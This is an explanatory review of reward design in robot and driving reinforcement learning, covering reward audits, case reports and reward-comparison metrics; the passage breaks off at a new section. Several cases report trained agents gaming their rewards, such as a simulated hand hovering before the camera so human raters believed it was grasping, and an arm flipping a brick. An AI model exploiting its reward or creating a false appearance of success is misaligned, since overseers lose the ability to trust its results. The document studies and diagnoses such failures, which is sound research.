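With Knox's numbers, 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If the route is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 50 km on the successful trips and 5 km on the failed one. The reward therefore favours driving over parking as long as the car goes more than 55 km between collisions.

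Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the two rewards that had passed the second check. With a time limit of 20 seconds, the junction reward breaks even at about five successful turns per crash, or one collision every 0.11 km. The time limit in the same paper was 60 seconds at junctions where the car's view was blocked, which lowers the return for staying parked to −3. If nothing else changes, the reward then breaks even at fewer than two successful turns per crash, so it is more lenient toward crashes where driving is more dangerous.

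The crowd reward was the strictest of the nine, but it allowed one collision every 1.02 km. That is about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

The comparison is rough because the human figures count collisions reported to the police, and the estimate for drunk teenagers multiplies the sober rate by 37. The researchers also had to guess some route lengths, and a kilometre through a crowd is riskier than an average kilometre of road. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, and the researchers say it shouldn't be judged by road-safety standards. Even so, the combined error would have to be a factor of 2,000 to change the result for the strictest reward.

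These figures describe what the written reward allows, and the trained cars may have crashed much less often. Any policy earns more by avoiding a crash, and a good learner may avoid nearly all crashes. The audit therefore provides no evidence about accidents on real roads, but it does show that a high return under these rewards is not evidence of safe driving.

In Knox's example, the collision penalty would have to be about 2,000 to require 2,000 km between collisions, and about 100,000 to require 100,000 km. Setting a penalty that large may not be enough, because some learning algorithms clip every reward to a fixed range. Knox warns about this with the example of a reward of 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty shrinks to 1, and driving with one collision for every arrival scores the same as staying parked.

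### Would a heavy penalty stop the car from moving?

Knox and colleagues discuss an objection to such large penalties. Beginners crash often, so if the penalty for crashing is very large, the algorithm will correctly learn to keep the car parked and will never get the practice it needs. The table shows the largest penalty at which driving earns at least as much as parking, again with a reward of 10 for arriving and 0 for parking.

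| Trips that end in a crash | Largest penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,990 |

A crash penalty of 50 is too high for a learner that crashes on half its trips, but much too low to make a skilled one drive as safely as a person.

*DriveMind* (2025), which compares several driving rewards, gives the objection some support. One of its rewards was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and cars trained on it with PPO ended up barely moving. But that reward gives nothing for progress, so standing still is one of its best policies no matter how small the penalty. A richer reward in the same comparison is a better example. It gave credit for forward driving but penalized collisions most heavily, and cars trained on it drove comfortably but were often too cautious.

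Knox and colleagues reply that an engineer can begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, so that crashes are rare. Alternatively, the engineer can write the full penalty into the true reward but train with a smaller one at first, raising it as the car improves. The smaller penalty is a temporary form of shaping, and the learner trains on the true reward once the penalty reaches its full value.

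They also argue that the objection is flawed because how lenient the penalty needs to be depends on how well the car currently drives, and a description of good driving shouldn't change with the driver's skill. This seems right, although they didn't test either remedy. They leave it to future work to show that algorithms can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks.

### Why the audit found no blatant loopholes

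To check for a loophole, an auditor takes a drive that shows bad behaviour and changes it just enough to remove that behaviour. If the original drive earns more reward than the changed one, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour. Knox and colleagues describe only one case, the racing game. Its reward function penalised distance from the middle of the track, and the game's researchers reported that the cars kept to the middle even when this wasn't the best line.

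Knox and colleagues suspect that tuning had already removed any loopholes that were more obvious. Papers whose cars never learned to drive are also less likely to appear at a top venue.

Tuning is much less likely to remove the flaws that the second and third checks detect. An engineer watching a half-trained car sees it drive and sometimes crash, which looks like ordinary imperfect learning. The engineer can't see from the video that the crash earned 501 points and that staying parked would have earned none. Finding this out requires a few lines of arithmetic.

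The audit can't show that trial and error caused these flaws, because all eight teams that described their process had tuned their rewards, leaving no untuned group for comparison. Engineers may lower the collision penalty until the car starts moving, and Knox and colleagues say that low penalties partly made up for the difficulty of exploration. But a team could also have chosen a low penalty at the start and never reconsidered it.

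### Later audits

Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed driving rewards in 2024 and found many of the same problems. Most of the papers simply added the reward terms together. Nine left out comfort, and none adapted the reward to the driving context, such as weather or road type. Some progress terms rewarded speed or distance in any direction, so a car could earn reward while driving away from its destination. The two reviews aren't independent, because five of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail appear in both. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision, so a parked car would also collect it.

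Abouelazm and colleagues found no complete method for validating a driving reward. The eight checks came closest, but the researchers consider them hard to apply by hand, especially when looking for bad behaviour that a reward encourages but nobody has foreseen. They suggest using programs that generate dangerous traffic situations as a starting point for automatic checks.

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of this work before training. The engineer describes the car and its reward as a small formal model, and a program searches the model for violations of a stated rule. One rule is that when the car gets too close to an obstacle, rewards for comfort and progress must not make up for the safety penalty. If the program finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that led to it, so the engineer can see what to fix. The program can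 only check whether the model follows the rules someone has written down.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, audited a benchmark score that several teams now use as a reward. The benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a planned drive of four seconds. Each part of the score lies between 0 and 1:

score = no collision · stays on road · (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12

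Knox and colleagues' checks give a mixed result here. Causing a crash with another vehicle brings the score to 0, because the collision term multiplies everything else. A parked car that gets nothing for progress and full marks for the last two terms scores 7/12, or about 0.58. Parking therefore scores higher than crashing, which was not the case for seven of the older rewards. But a perfect drive scores only 1, so driving has a higher average score than parking as long as there are more than 1.4 perfect drives for every crash.

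Zhu and colleagues looked for three kinds of blind spot: behaviour that the score leaves out, differences that vanish because part of the score records only a pass or a fail, and changes to a planned drive that the simulator smooths away before scoring it. They also tested whether gains in score last when the planner keeps replanning during the drive. The score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. To show this, they built 42 pairs of drives that matched in everything else the score measures, with one car in each pair travelling an average of 8.8 metres the wrong way. The average difference in score was about 0.00002.

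They then checked whether planners trained on the score got worse in this respect. For the smaller version of a planner called ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its rating for driving in the correct direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both. Its score rose from 0.738 to 0.846 and its direction rating from 0.946 to 0.963. Zhu and colleagues note that NoRD started from a lower score and had more room to improve. A planner may therefore get worse on an attribute missing from its reward, but it doesn't always. The drops in direction rating were small, but these results are stronger evidence than a reading of the reward alone because they come from trained planners.

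An audit can also cover learned rewards. *CriticHack* (2026) tested Robometer, a model that scores images of a robot arm at work. In one stacking task, training on its scores made the robot more likely to stack the wrong object. *CriticHack* fixed this by returning every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place in the simulator and scoring newly rendered images, so that moving the wrong object earned no reward. In three training runs, success rose from 19% to 82%, and no run ended with the robot stacking the wrong object. A simpler fix, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on a task with drawers because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

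### When tuning is acceptable, and how to record it

Knox and colleagues accept tuning a shaping reward that is declared separately, since this leaves the stated problem unchanged. They also accept changing the true reward when watching the car has shown that it measures an outcome badly. They discuss the example of a progress reward based on the share of the route that the car completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway would get the same progress reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. An engineer who noticed this during training and rewrote the progress term would be correcting the description of the task. But raising the progress weight because the car was learning slowly would change the task to make learning easier.

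Designers could take some weights from sources outside the training loop. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms share a unit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth $20, a death should weigh 580,000 times as much as a completed trip. Knox and colleagues found some driving outcomes easier to price than they had expected, which makes them optimistic about the approach.

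A legitimate correction and an illegitimate one can look identical in the code, so a reader needs to know why the engineer made the change. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes recording such reasons in a document called a Reward Report. In it, designers would state what feedback the system learns from, which performance metrics they considered and why they chose each part of the reward. They would also specify when they must revise the report, for example after the system has been used and the results evaluated. Gilbert and colleagues want regulators, standards bodies and civil-society groups to be able to use these reports to question a design.

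Such a report would have supplied much of what Knox and colleagues had to request by email. It wouldn't make a reward correct, since a team could honestly record that it lowered the collision penalty until the car moved. But an auditor who read this would know to check the collision penalty first.

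## Case reports from robot training

In a case report, somebody sees a robot doing the wrong thing and looks for the cause, whereas in an audit, they start from the written reward and work out which behaviour it favours. The cause of the bad behaviour may be a term in the reward, a flaw in the simulator or a mistake in the engineer's own tests. All three can look alike on video, and an engineer who tunes by trial and error is likely to respond to any of them by changing the reward.

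### The arm that flipped a Lego brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm never learned the task, so they added rewards for partial progress. In the published version, the arm gets a reward of 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 once the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table and 1 when the bricks are stacked. Other reward terms rise smoothly as the gripper nears the brick and the brick nears the stack.

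While Popov and colleagues were designing this reward, the arm learned to flip the brick over. They explain that they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. According to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the reward term measured the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the brick.

The brick's bottom face is at height zero when the brick stands normally on the table, and one brick higher when it sits on the blue brick as intended. Flipping the brick upside down also raises that face to about one brick above the table, so flipping earns about as much reward as stacking and takes far less skill.

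Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller description would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions seem obvious once the arm has flipped the brick but are easy to forget beforehand.

Popov and colleagues mention two other failures. In one, the arm learned a grip that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Rough arithmetic with the published values shows how the second failure could happen. Suppose 100 time steps remain and letting go means 5 steps without reward. Holding on earns 25 points, and a successful stack earns 95. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to stack earns more on average only if the arm succeeds more than about 26% of the time. An arm that succeeds less often earns more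 by holding on, so it may never get the practice it needs.

### The hand that only appeared to grasp

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, didn't write a reward at all. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network then learned to predict a reward for each time step, using the formula

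P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. If people choose clip 1 nine times out of ten, the best fit puts R₁ about 2.2 points above R₂. The robot trains on the predicted reward while people continue to compare new clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The predicted reward was based only on which video clips people preferred. From that camera, a hand in front of the object looked much like a hand around it, so hovering in the right place earned a high reward. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

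More comparisons from the same camera would probably have made things worse, because people would have kept approving the same illusion. Christiano and colleagues found that continued feedback catches other mistakes. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. A person watching can notice endless rallies but can't see depth in a flat picture. An engineer who tunes a hand-written reward by watching video from one angle can't see depth either.

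Neither the report on the brick nor the one on the hand includes figures for how many training runs went wrong or how long the problem took to find.

### A humanoid that crept forward

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a single project in much more detail. Working alone with a laptop, Bora used PPO to train a simulated 1.91-metre-tall humanoid, adding skills in four stages over about 13,500 iterations. The policy controlled ten leg joints and the waist.

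The robot crept forward when told to stand still. Its reward for following a speed command was a Gaussian (bell-shaped) term, exp(−v²/σ²), where v is the difference between the commanded and actual speed and σ was 0.5 metres per second. Engineers often use this term because it is smooth and never exceeds 1. But it is nearly flat around its peak, so the robot still receives a reward of 0.85 when it drifts at 0.2 metres per second.

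For small v, the loss from drifting is about v²/σ², so halving the speed cuts the loss to a quarter. Bora suggests that stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still. If this benefit is proportional to speed, halving the speed only halves the benefit, so the benefit is larger than the loss at a low enough speed. The table uses an invented benefit of 1 point per metre per second.

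| Drift (m/s) | Gaussian term | With balance benefit | With benefit and linear cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.990 | 1.040 | 0.965 |
| 0.1 | 0.961 | 1.061 | 0.911 |
| 0.2 | 0.852 | 1.052 | 0.752 |
| 0.4 | 0.527 | 0.927 | 0.327 |

The last column includes Bora's solution, a penalty of 1.5 times the drift speed that applies only when the command is to stand still. Because this penalty is also proportional to speed, it outweighs the benefit even at very low speeds. It reduced the measured drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

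An engineer might instead have raised the weight on the Gaussian term. In the example, doubling the weight lowers the drift speed that earns the most reward from 0.13 to 0.06 metres per second, and doubling it again lowers the speed to 0.03. The robot would improve each time, which would encourage the engineer to continue, but no weight would make standing still the best policy, because the term has the wrong shape.

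### The waist at its limit

For training on rough ground, Bora removed the penalty on twisting the waist, because the settings came from a robot that turns at the hips. The new robot then held its waist at the 45° limit at every time step. Its average reward was 27.4 and it fell in 2.8% of runs, compared with 25.7 and 5.3% for the policy Bora later corrected.

The two reward totals aren't strictly comparable because the correction changed the reward function, but anyone choosing between the policies by reward and fall rate would have picked the twisted one.

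The waist moved all the way to its limit because the reward had no term for its position. If turning further to one side always increases the reward, even slightly, the best position is the joint's limit. A penalty on the square of the angle would pull the waist back, by an amount that depends on the penalty's weight. If twisting adds 0.1 points per radian, the best angle is 0.5 radians (about 29°) with a weight of 0.1, and about 3° with a weight of 1.

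Bora eventually replaced the penalty on the waist with a reward for matching a target angle. The robot receives this target, which is up to 40° in either direction and is zero half of the time. Bora recommends checking that the reward includes every joint the policy controls, which an engineer can do by reading the code, without training anything.

### Seven changes that could not work

Bora also tried to teach the robot to stand on one leg. Bora wrote a reference motion by hand as a sequence of joint angles, rewarded the robot for following it, and heavily penalized falling. The robot kept both feet on the ground.

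Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting state and the policy's exploration. Each altered the quantity it was meant to alter, but none got the robot to stand on one leg when the policy ran without random exploration.

The reference motion was physically impossible because, although it respected every joint limit, the lifted pose put the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. Any robot that held the pose would fall over. The best a policy could do was find a motion that was close to the reference and didn't end in a fall, such as keeping both feet down. Changing the reward could only change which feasible motion the policy settled on.

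Tilting the supporting leg moves the centre of mass by about 0.95 centimetres per degree, so correcting the pose takes about 22°. Bora used 20°, which was within the joint's 27° limit and left an error of 2 centimetres. When the simulator played back the corrected motion without a learned policy, the foot stayed clear of the ground throughout.

Even then, a policy that had to learn the tilt from reward alone moved the joint by only 1° to 3° of the required 20°. Bora therefore added the reference motion directly to the motor commands, so that the policy only had to learn corrections to it.

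The seven failed changes show how tuning can waste time even when every round seems to make progress. An engineer who sees a term respond to a new weight may conclude that the weight needs more adjustment. Checking the centre of mass would have taken one calculation. But Bora doesn't describe the seven changes individually, so a reader can't judge how thorough they were.

### How the engineer's measurements can mislead

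Bora made the leg-lift task harder in stages. The training program used a rule called a curriculum gate, which enlarged the reference motion whenever the robot's average tracking error was below 0.25 radians (about 14°). The robot passed every check, so the program enlarged the motion seven times, about as fast as its settings allowed, even though the robot hadn't learned to lift its leg.

The average hid the failure. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59°, or about 1.03 radians. But the gate averaged the error over ten joints and the whole motion. If the hip was wrong for about 30% of the time, it added only

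1.03 · 0.3 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians

to the average. The logged average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, far below the limit. If every other joint had been perfect, the hip would have had to miss by about 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, before the gate refused.

A rule against falling wouldn't have helped, since a robot with both feet on the ground doesn't fall. Bora recommends using the largest error among the joints that are supposed to move and checking the result directly. Here, that means checking that the lifted foot carries less than 1 newton for part of the motion and reaches a minimum height.

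A height check alone had also misled Bora. During training, the foot seemed to reach 61% to 69% of its target height, but without exploration noise it didn't lift at all. The noise had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised its centre of mass while the foot still carried about 360 newtons.

The opposite mistake is to set a target that no policy can meet. One of Bora's gates required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but at half size, the reference motion itself achieved only about 30%. An engineer who didn't know this could keep changing the reward without ever passing the gate.

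In Bora's test of how well the robot withstood pushes, a push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over 50%. The test had started all the simulated robots together and pushed them after the same delay, so each push hit them all at nearly the same point in their stride. The weaker push happened to hit when they were easier to knock over. Testing more robots in the same way would have made the result look more precise without correcting the error.

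Bora then spread the pushes randomly over one second, which is longer than one step cycle.

| Push | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls while walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| Falls while standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

Stronger pushes now caused more falls, and a large difference between left and right disappeared. An engineer who had believed the original test might have added a reward term to correct a one-sided weakness that the robot didn't have.

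Another script reported the largest push the robot survived from at least one direction, but Bora wanted to test whether it survived pushes from every direction. The result looked good even though 38% of robots fell when pushed from another direction.

All of this comes from one person's account of one series of training runs, with a single random seed and no physical robot. Bora also calculated the robot's mass as if its parts were solid, and used the simulator's motor limits instead of those of the intended motors. The figures might therefore change if the runs were repeated. The explanations depend less on the particular robot, since anyone can check the arithmetic behind the flat reward term, the diluted average and the misplaced centre of mass.

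### Carrying a reward over to another robot

A reward can also fail because it uses a number chosen for a different body. *PhySA* (2026) describes a reward that included a bonus for standing upright, which the robot earned when its body was above 1.1 metres. The researchers had set that threshold for a standard simulated humanoid that stands at 1.43 metres. They then used the same code with a simulated Unitree G1, whose corresponding standing height is about 0.79 metres, below the threshold.

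The smaller robot could not reach the height threshold even when it stood perfectly, so it lost 10 points at every step. Changing one line to set the threshold at 0.61 metres raised the share of steps that earned the bonus from 0% to 94.1%.

The correction didn't reproduce the smoother movement that *PhySA* had reported for the original humanoid. The remaining difference was 1.7% and not statistically significant. The experiment used a different simulator and a different robot, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

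### When the simulator is wrong

A policy trained in a simulator can earn reward by exploiting the simulator's errors. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a small four-legged robot whose reward was simply the distance it moved in the desired direction. In early experiments, simulated robots earned high rewards by jittering their feet. The same movement didn't carry the real robot forward.

The researchers kept the reward and changed how the simulator handled contact between the feet and the ground. In separate experiments, the real robot learned to walk with the same reward after 80 minutes of practice. It did so in all five trials with each of two learning algorithms. This suggests that the reward described the task well enough and that the problem was in the early simulator. An engineer who hadn't compared training in the simulator with training on the real robot might have added a penalty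 for fast foot movements, which could also have slowed down a good gait.

*The Open Ant* also tested whether simulated performance predicts real performance. The researchers trained 2,304 policies in simulation and chose ten with speeds between 13 and 23 centimetres per second. All ten walked in the right direction on the real robot, but the fastest in simulation came sixth. The data were limited to ten minutes per policy, and some of the slower policies got tangled in the robot's cable. But tuning requires telling which of two policies is better, and the simulation results weren't a reliable guide to that here.

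The consequences can be more serious with a stronger robot. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (Fey, Margolis and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot arm to throw a ball as far as possible. The training used six versions of the simulator, each with a different model of the arm's motors, and the resulting policies were tested on a real arm. The policy from the unmodified simulator moved the arm erratically and didn't throw the ball. Two policies trained with random variation in the simulated motors were also unstable.

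The best version used a neural network, trained on recordings from the real arm, to correct the simulated motors. It produced the longest real throws and the smallest gap between simulation and reality. Since the task was the same each time, this is good evidence that the simulator made the difference. With the corrected simulator, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot with the arm on its back threw a 100-gram ball about 20 metres.

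During development, two of the robot arm's links failed and a third bent slightly, because the athletic movements put too much stress on them. Fey and colleagues reinforced the arm and suggest including structural limits in future training. An engineer watching the simulation wouldn't have seen the problem, because simulated links don't break unless someone has programmed them to.

### Problems that appear only on hardware

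*Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a walking robot version of the snowman from Disney's *Frozen* films, with a heavy head on a slim neck under a costume. The small neck motors frequently overheated in early experiments, and the robot's footsteps were too loud for the character.

A standard simulator doesn't track motor temperature, so adjusting the existing reward weights could not have given the policy direct information that a motor was getting hot. Müller and colleagues measured how the motors warmed up, added this to the simulator and gave the policy the temperature as an input. They also penalised a motor for warming too quickly for the margin it had left. Another penalty, on sudden changes in the feet's vertical speed, made the robot 13.5 decibels quieter. They had to cap this penalty because the simulator sometimes produced huge speed changes on contact that could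 disrupt learning.

This is the kind of tuning that Knox and colleagues accept, because the designers had learned from the hardware that their reward left out something important.

A success rate can miss such problems. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a Unitree H1-2 humanoid got up in all ten hardware trials. But its joints then began to oscillate rapidly, and the researchers intervened for safety. They blame a mismatch between real and simulated damping and plan to encourage smoother actions in training. *AGILE* (2026), which describes training humanoids on five tasks, lists policies too aggressive for real motors among the main problems during development. The team judged the final hardware results only qualitatively because it had no motion-capture system.

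A real robot can behave badly even when neither the reward nor the policy is at fault. In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) taught a Unitree G1 humanoid a 43-second Japanese festival dance and tested eleven versions on the real robot. Some policies that danced well in simulation made the real robot tremble, veer and fall. The export software had silently written wrong settings into the policy file, and repairing the file solved the problem without retraining. Trembling like this would prompt an engineer to raise a smoothness penalty, even though the reward was not the cause.

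Shehata's third version danced better on hardware than the second but earned less reward in simulation, 35.4 compared with 40.3, so choosing between them by simulated reward would have meant keeping the worse one. Shehata had trained the third version with a simulated position sensor that drifted, as real ones do, so the policy learned not to rely on it. This made it follow the dance less exactly in simulation, but it was the first version to keep dancing without a safety rope. Shehata also used checked and repaired files from this version on, so the sensor training may not be the only reason it improved.

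### A hardware test with a comparison group

Another experiment in *CriticHack* with Robometer, the image-scoring model, provides the clearest measurement of a reward fault on hardware. A robot arm had to open the middle drawer of several. The researchers trained policies in simulation on different rewards, then ran 120 trials of each kind of policy on a real Franka arm.

| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
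|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's image score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Image score with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on the image score improved the success rate but nearly tripled the number of wrong-drawer failures. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have approved of the training. Most early failures achieved very little and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much higher. Training therefore replaced the low-scoring failures with successes and wrong-drawer openings.

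Because the researchers used the same starting policy and training method with each reward, they can attribute the difference to the reward. The gap in wrong-drawer failures between the image score and the completion record was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The result shows that a fault can carry over from simulation to a real robot while success improves. It isn't a failure rate for tuned rewards, because the reward was a learned model and not a hand-tuned sum.

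### Why the cases cannot be counted

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of programs exploiting badly specified objectives by 2020. Nobody knows how many training projects those examples came from, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. People also have more reason to publish an amusing failure, such as the flipped brick, than a routine one, such as a slightly inefficient gait.

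The cases also leave out failures that nobody noticed, and these may differ from the ones people report. A flipped brick is obvious on video, but Bora's diluted average was visible only to someone who checked the hip separately, and *CriticHack* found the wrong-drawer problem by sorting failures by type. A team that recorded only success and average error would have missed both problems.

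## Trials of tools that check a reward against human preferences

An engineer watching a robot misbehave can rarely tell whether the reward is the cause, so some researchers have tried to check rewards without training a robot on them. They either measure how far a reward is from a correct one, or count how often it gives the higher score to whichever of two trajectories a person prefers.

### Why training a policy is a poor test

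Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call the usual test the rollout method, which means training a policy on the reward and then looking at what the policy does. This takes a full training run for every candidate reward. The test can also accept a bad reward or reject a good one, the latter when the algorithm learns badly from it.

A bad reward can also pass the test. Suppose a robot can reach three states, and its owner likes A best, then B, then C. A reward that ranks them A, C, B still sends the robot to A, so the test doesn't detect the error. If something later blocks the way to A, the robot goes to C, the state its owner likes least.

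### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing two rewards number by number doesn't work, because multiplying a reward by 100 or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but not which policies are best. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both changes. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

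Here the robot moves from state s to s′ by taking action a, and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Shaping lowers the reward for every step out of s by Φ(s), so it lowers the average reward for those steps by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions (single steps from one state to another) and turns it into a distance:

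D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. On one simple task, an approximate calculation took 17 seconds.

Gleave and colleagues use two rewards for a small grid to show what measuring the EPIC distance between rewards can add. If the robot always moves as commanded, both rewards have the same best route, along the middle row. If it can slip, the top row becomes the better route under one of them, because a penalty of 1 there is better than risking a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff. An engineer who trained a robot in the world without slipping would see no difference between the rewards, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

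In a larger experiment, a simulated point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers obtained several rewards from data, measured how far each was from the true reward, and trained new policies on each one. The table shows the distances calculated from three samples of movement, and the policies' average return under the true reward. Training on the true reward gave an average return of −5.2.

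| Reward | Random movement | Expert movement | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from compared trajectories | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage", faulty by design | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

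For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return, even after the researchers moved the wall. The two rewards learned from demonstrations also look like extreme cases of overfitting to a learner. The method used to learn them trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies returned about −5. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did five or six times worse.

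The Mirage reward equals the true one except near a decoy spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reached the decoy and expert movement never went near it, so in both samples the reward looked almost perfect. Of the samples, only the mixture of random and expert movement revealed the fault. Training a policy also revealed it, because the learner found the decoy. A quick distance calculation can screen out bad rewards, but it can miss a fault that training would reveal.

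### Later distances, and what they all require

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found that EPIC's averages include jumps between states that no robot could make, which is a problem when the rewards are learned. For example, a home robot's experience includes no teleporting across a room, so a reward model trained on that experience gives an arbitrary output for that jump. Their alternative distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose next states that the robot could plausibly reach.

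In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticised EPIC's limit on how much true return a robot can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The limit depends on the size of the rewards, not on the gap between the best and worst policies, so if that gap is narrow, a robot could lose most of it even when the EPIC distance between the two rewards is small. STARC metrics limit the loss as a share of the gap, and they are zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically. Over 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial worlds, one STARC metric correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC and DARD.

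STARC was less precise on a simulated robot arm, where the researchers had to estimate it from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for a reward and its exact opposite was 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates put the test rewards in the right order, but an engineer couldn't have used them to confirm that two rewards were equivalent.

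Missing data causes further errors. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of starting and finishing cells, but a robot that moves one cell at a time can experience fewer than 400 transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) adds more averages to the standardising step to make it less sensitive to such gaps.

All these methods measure the distance between two rewards, so they can show that a tuned reward is correct only if the reward it is compared with is correct. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a correct reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards produced by different methods and trusting the largest cluster. But engineers who share a bad habit, such as ranking states by how good they look, could also produce a large cluster of similar rewards.

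The distances could still help with tuning. If an engineer edits a reward only to speed up learning, the distance between the old and new versions should be zero. A larger distance is a warning that the edit has changed the task.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The researchers behind *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* replaced the correct reward with a person's preferences. The person says which of two trajectories is better, for many pairs, and the program checks whether the reward gives the better one a higher return. Knox and colleagues did this for a single pair when they compared a crash with a parked car. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient summarises the agreement over all the pairs:

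σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. This is the version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties, and it runs from −1 to 1.

The table applies it to Knox's driving reward, which gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. An entry can be a mixture of trajectories, which is scored by its average return.

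| Outcome | Average return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrives on 90% of trips, crashes on 10% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The reward's ranking matches the person's on five of them and differs only on whether the risky car is better than the parked one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. At a crash penalty of 90, the risky car and the parked car would tie and the score would be 5/√(6 · 5), or about 0.91, while any higher penalty would give a perfect score.

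The score also depends on the discount factor. One example is the robot that earned a point for each step towards its goal. If the score were based only on a person's preference that it walk to the goal rather than pace, it would be 1 at a discount factor of 0.9 and −1 at 0.99.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the score. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave it unchanged only if the two trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of starting states. Suppose two endless trajectories have returns of 10 and 8 and start in states with potentials of 5 and 0, respectively. Shaping subtracts the starting potential from each return, so the returns become 5 and 8. This reverses the trajectories' ranking, even though the best policies stay the same.

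### Choosing between finished rewards

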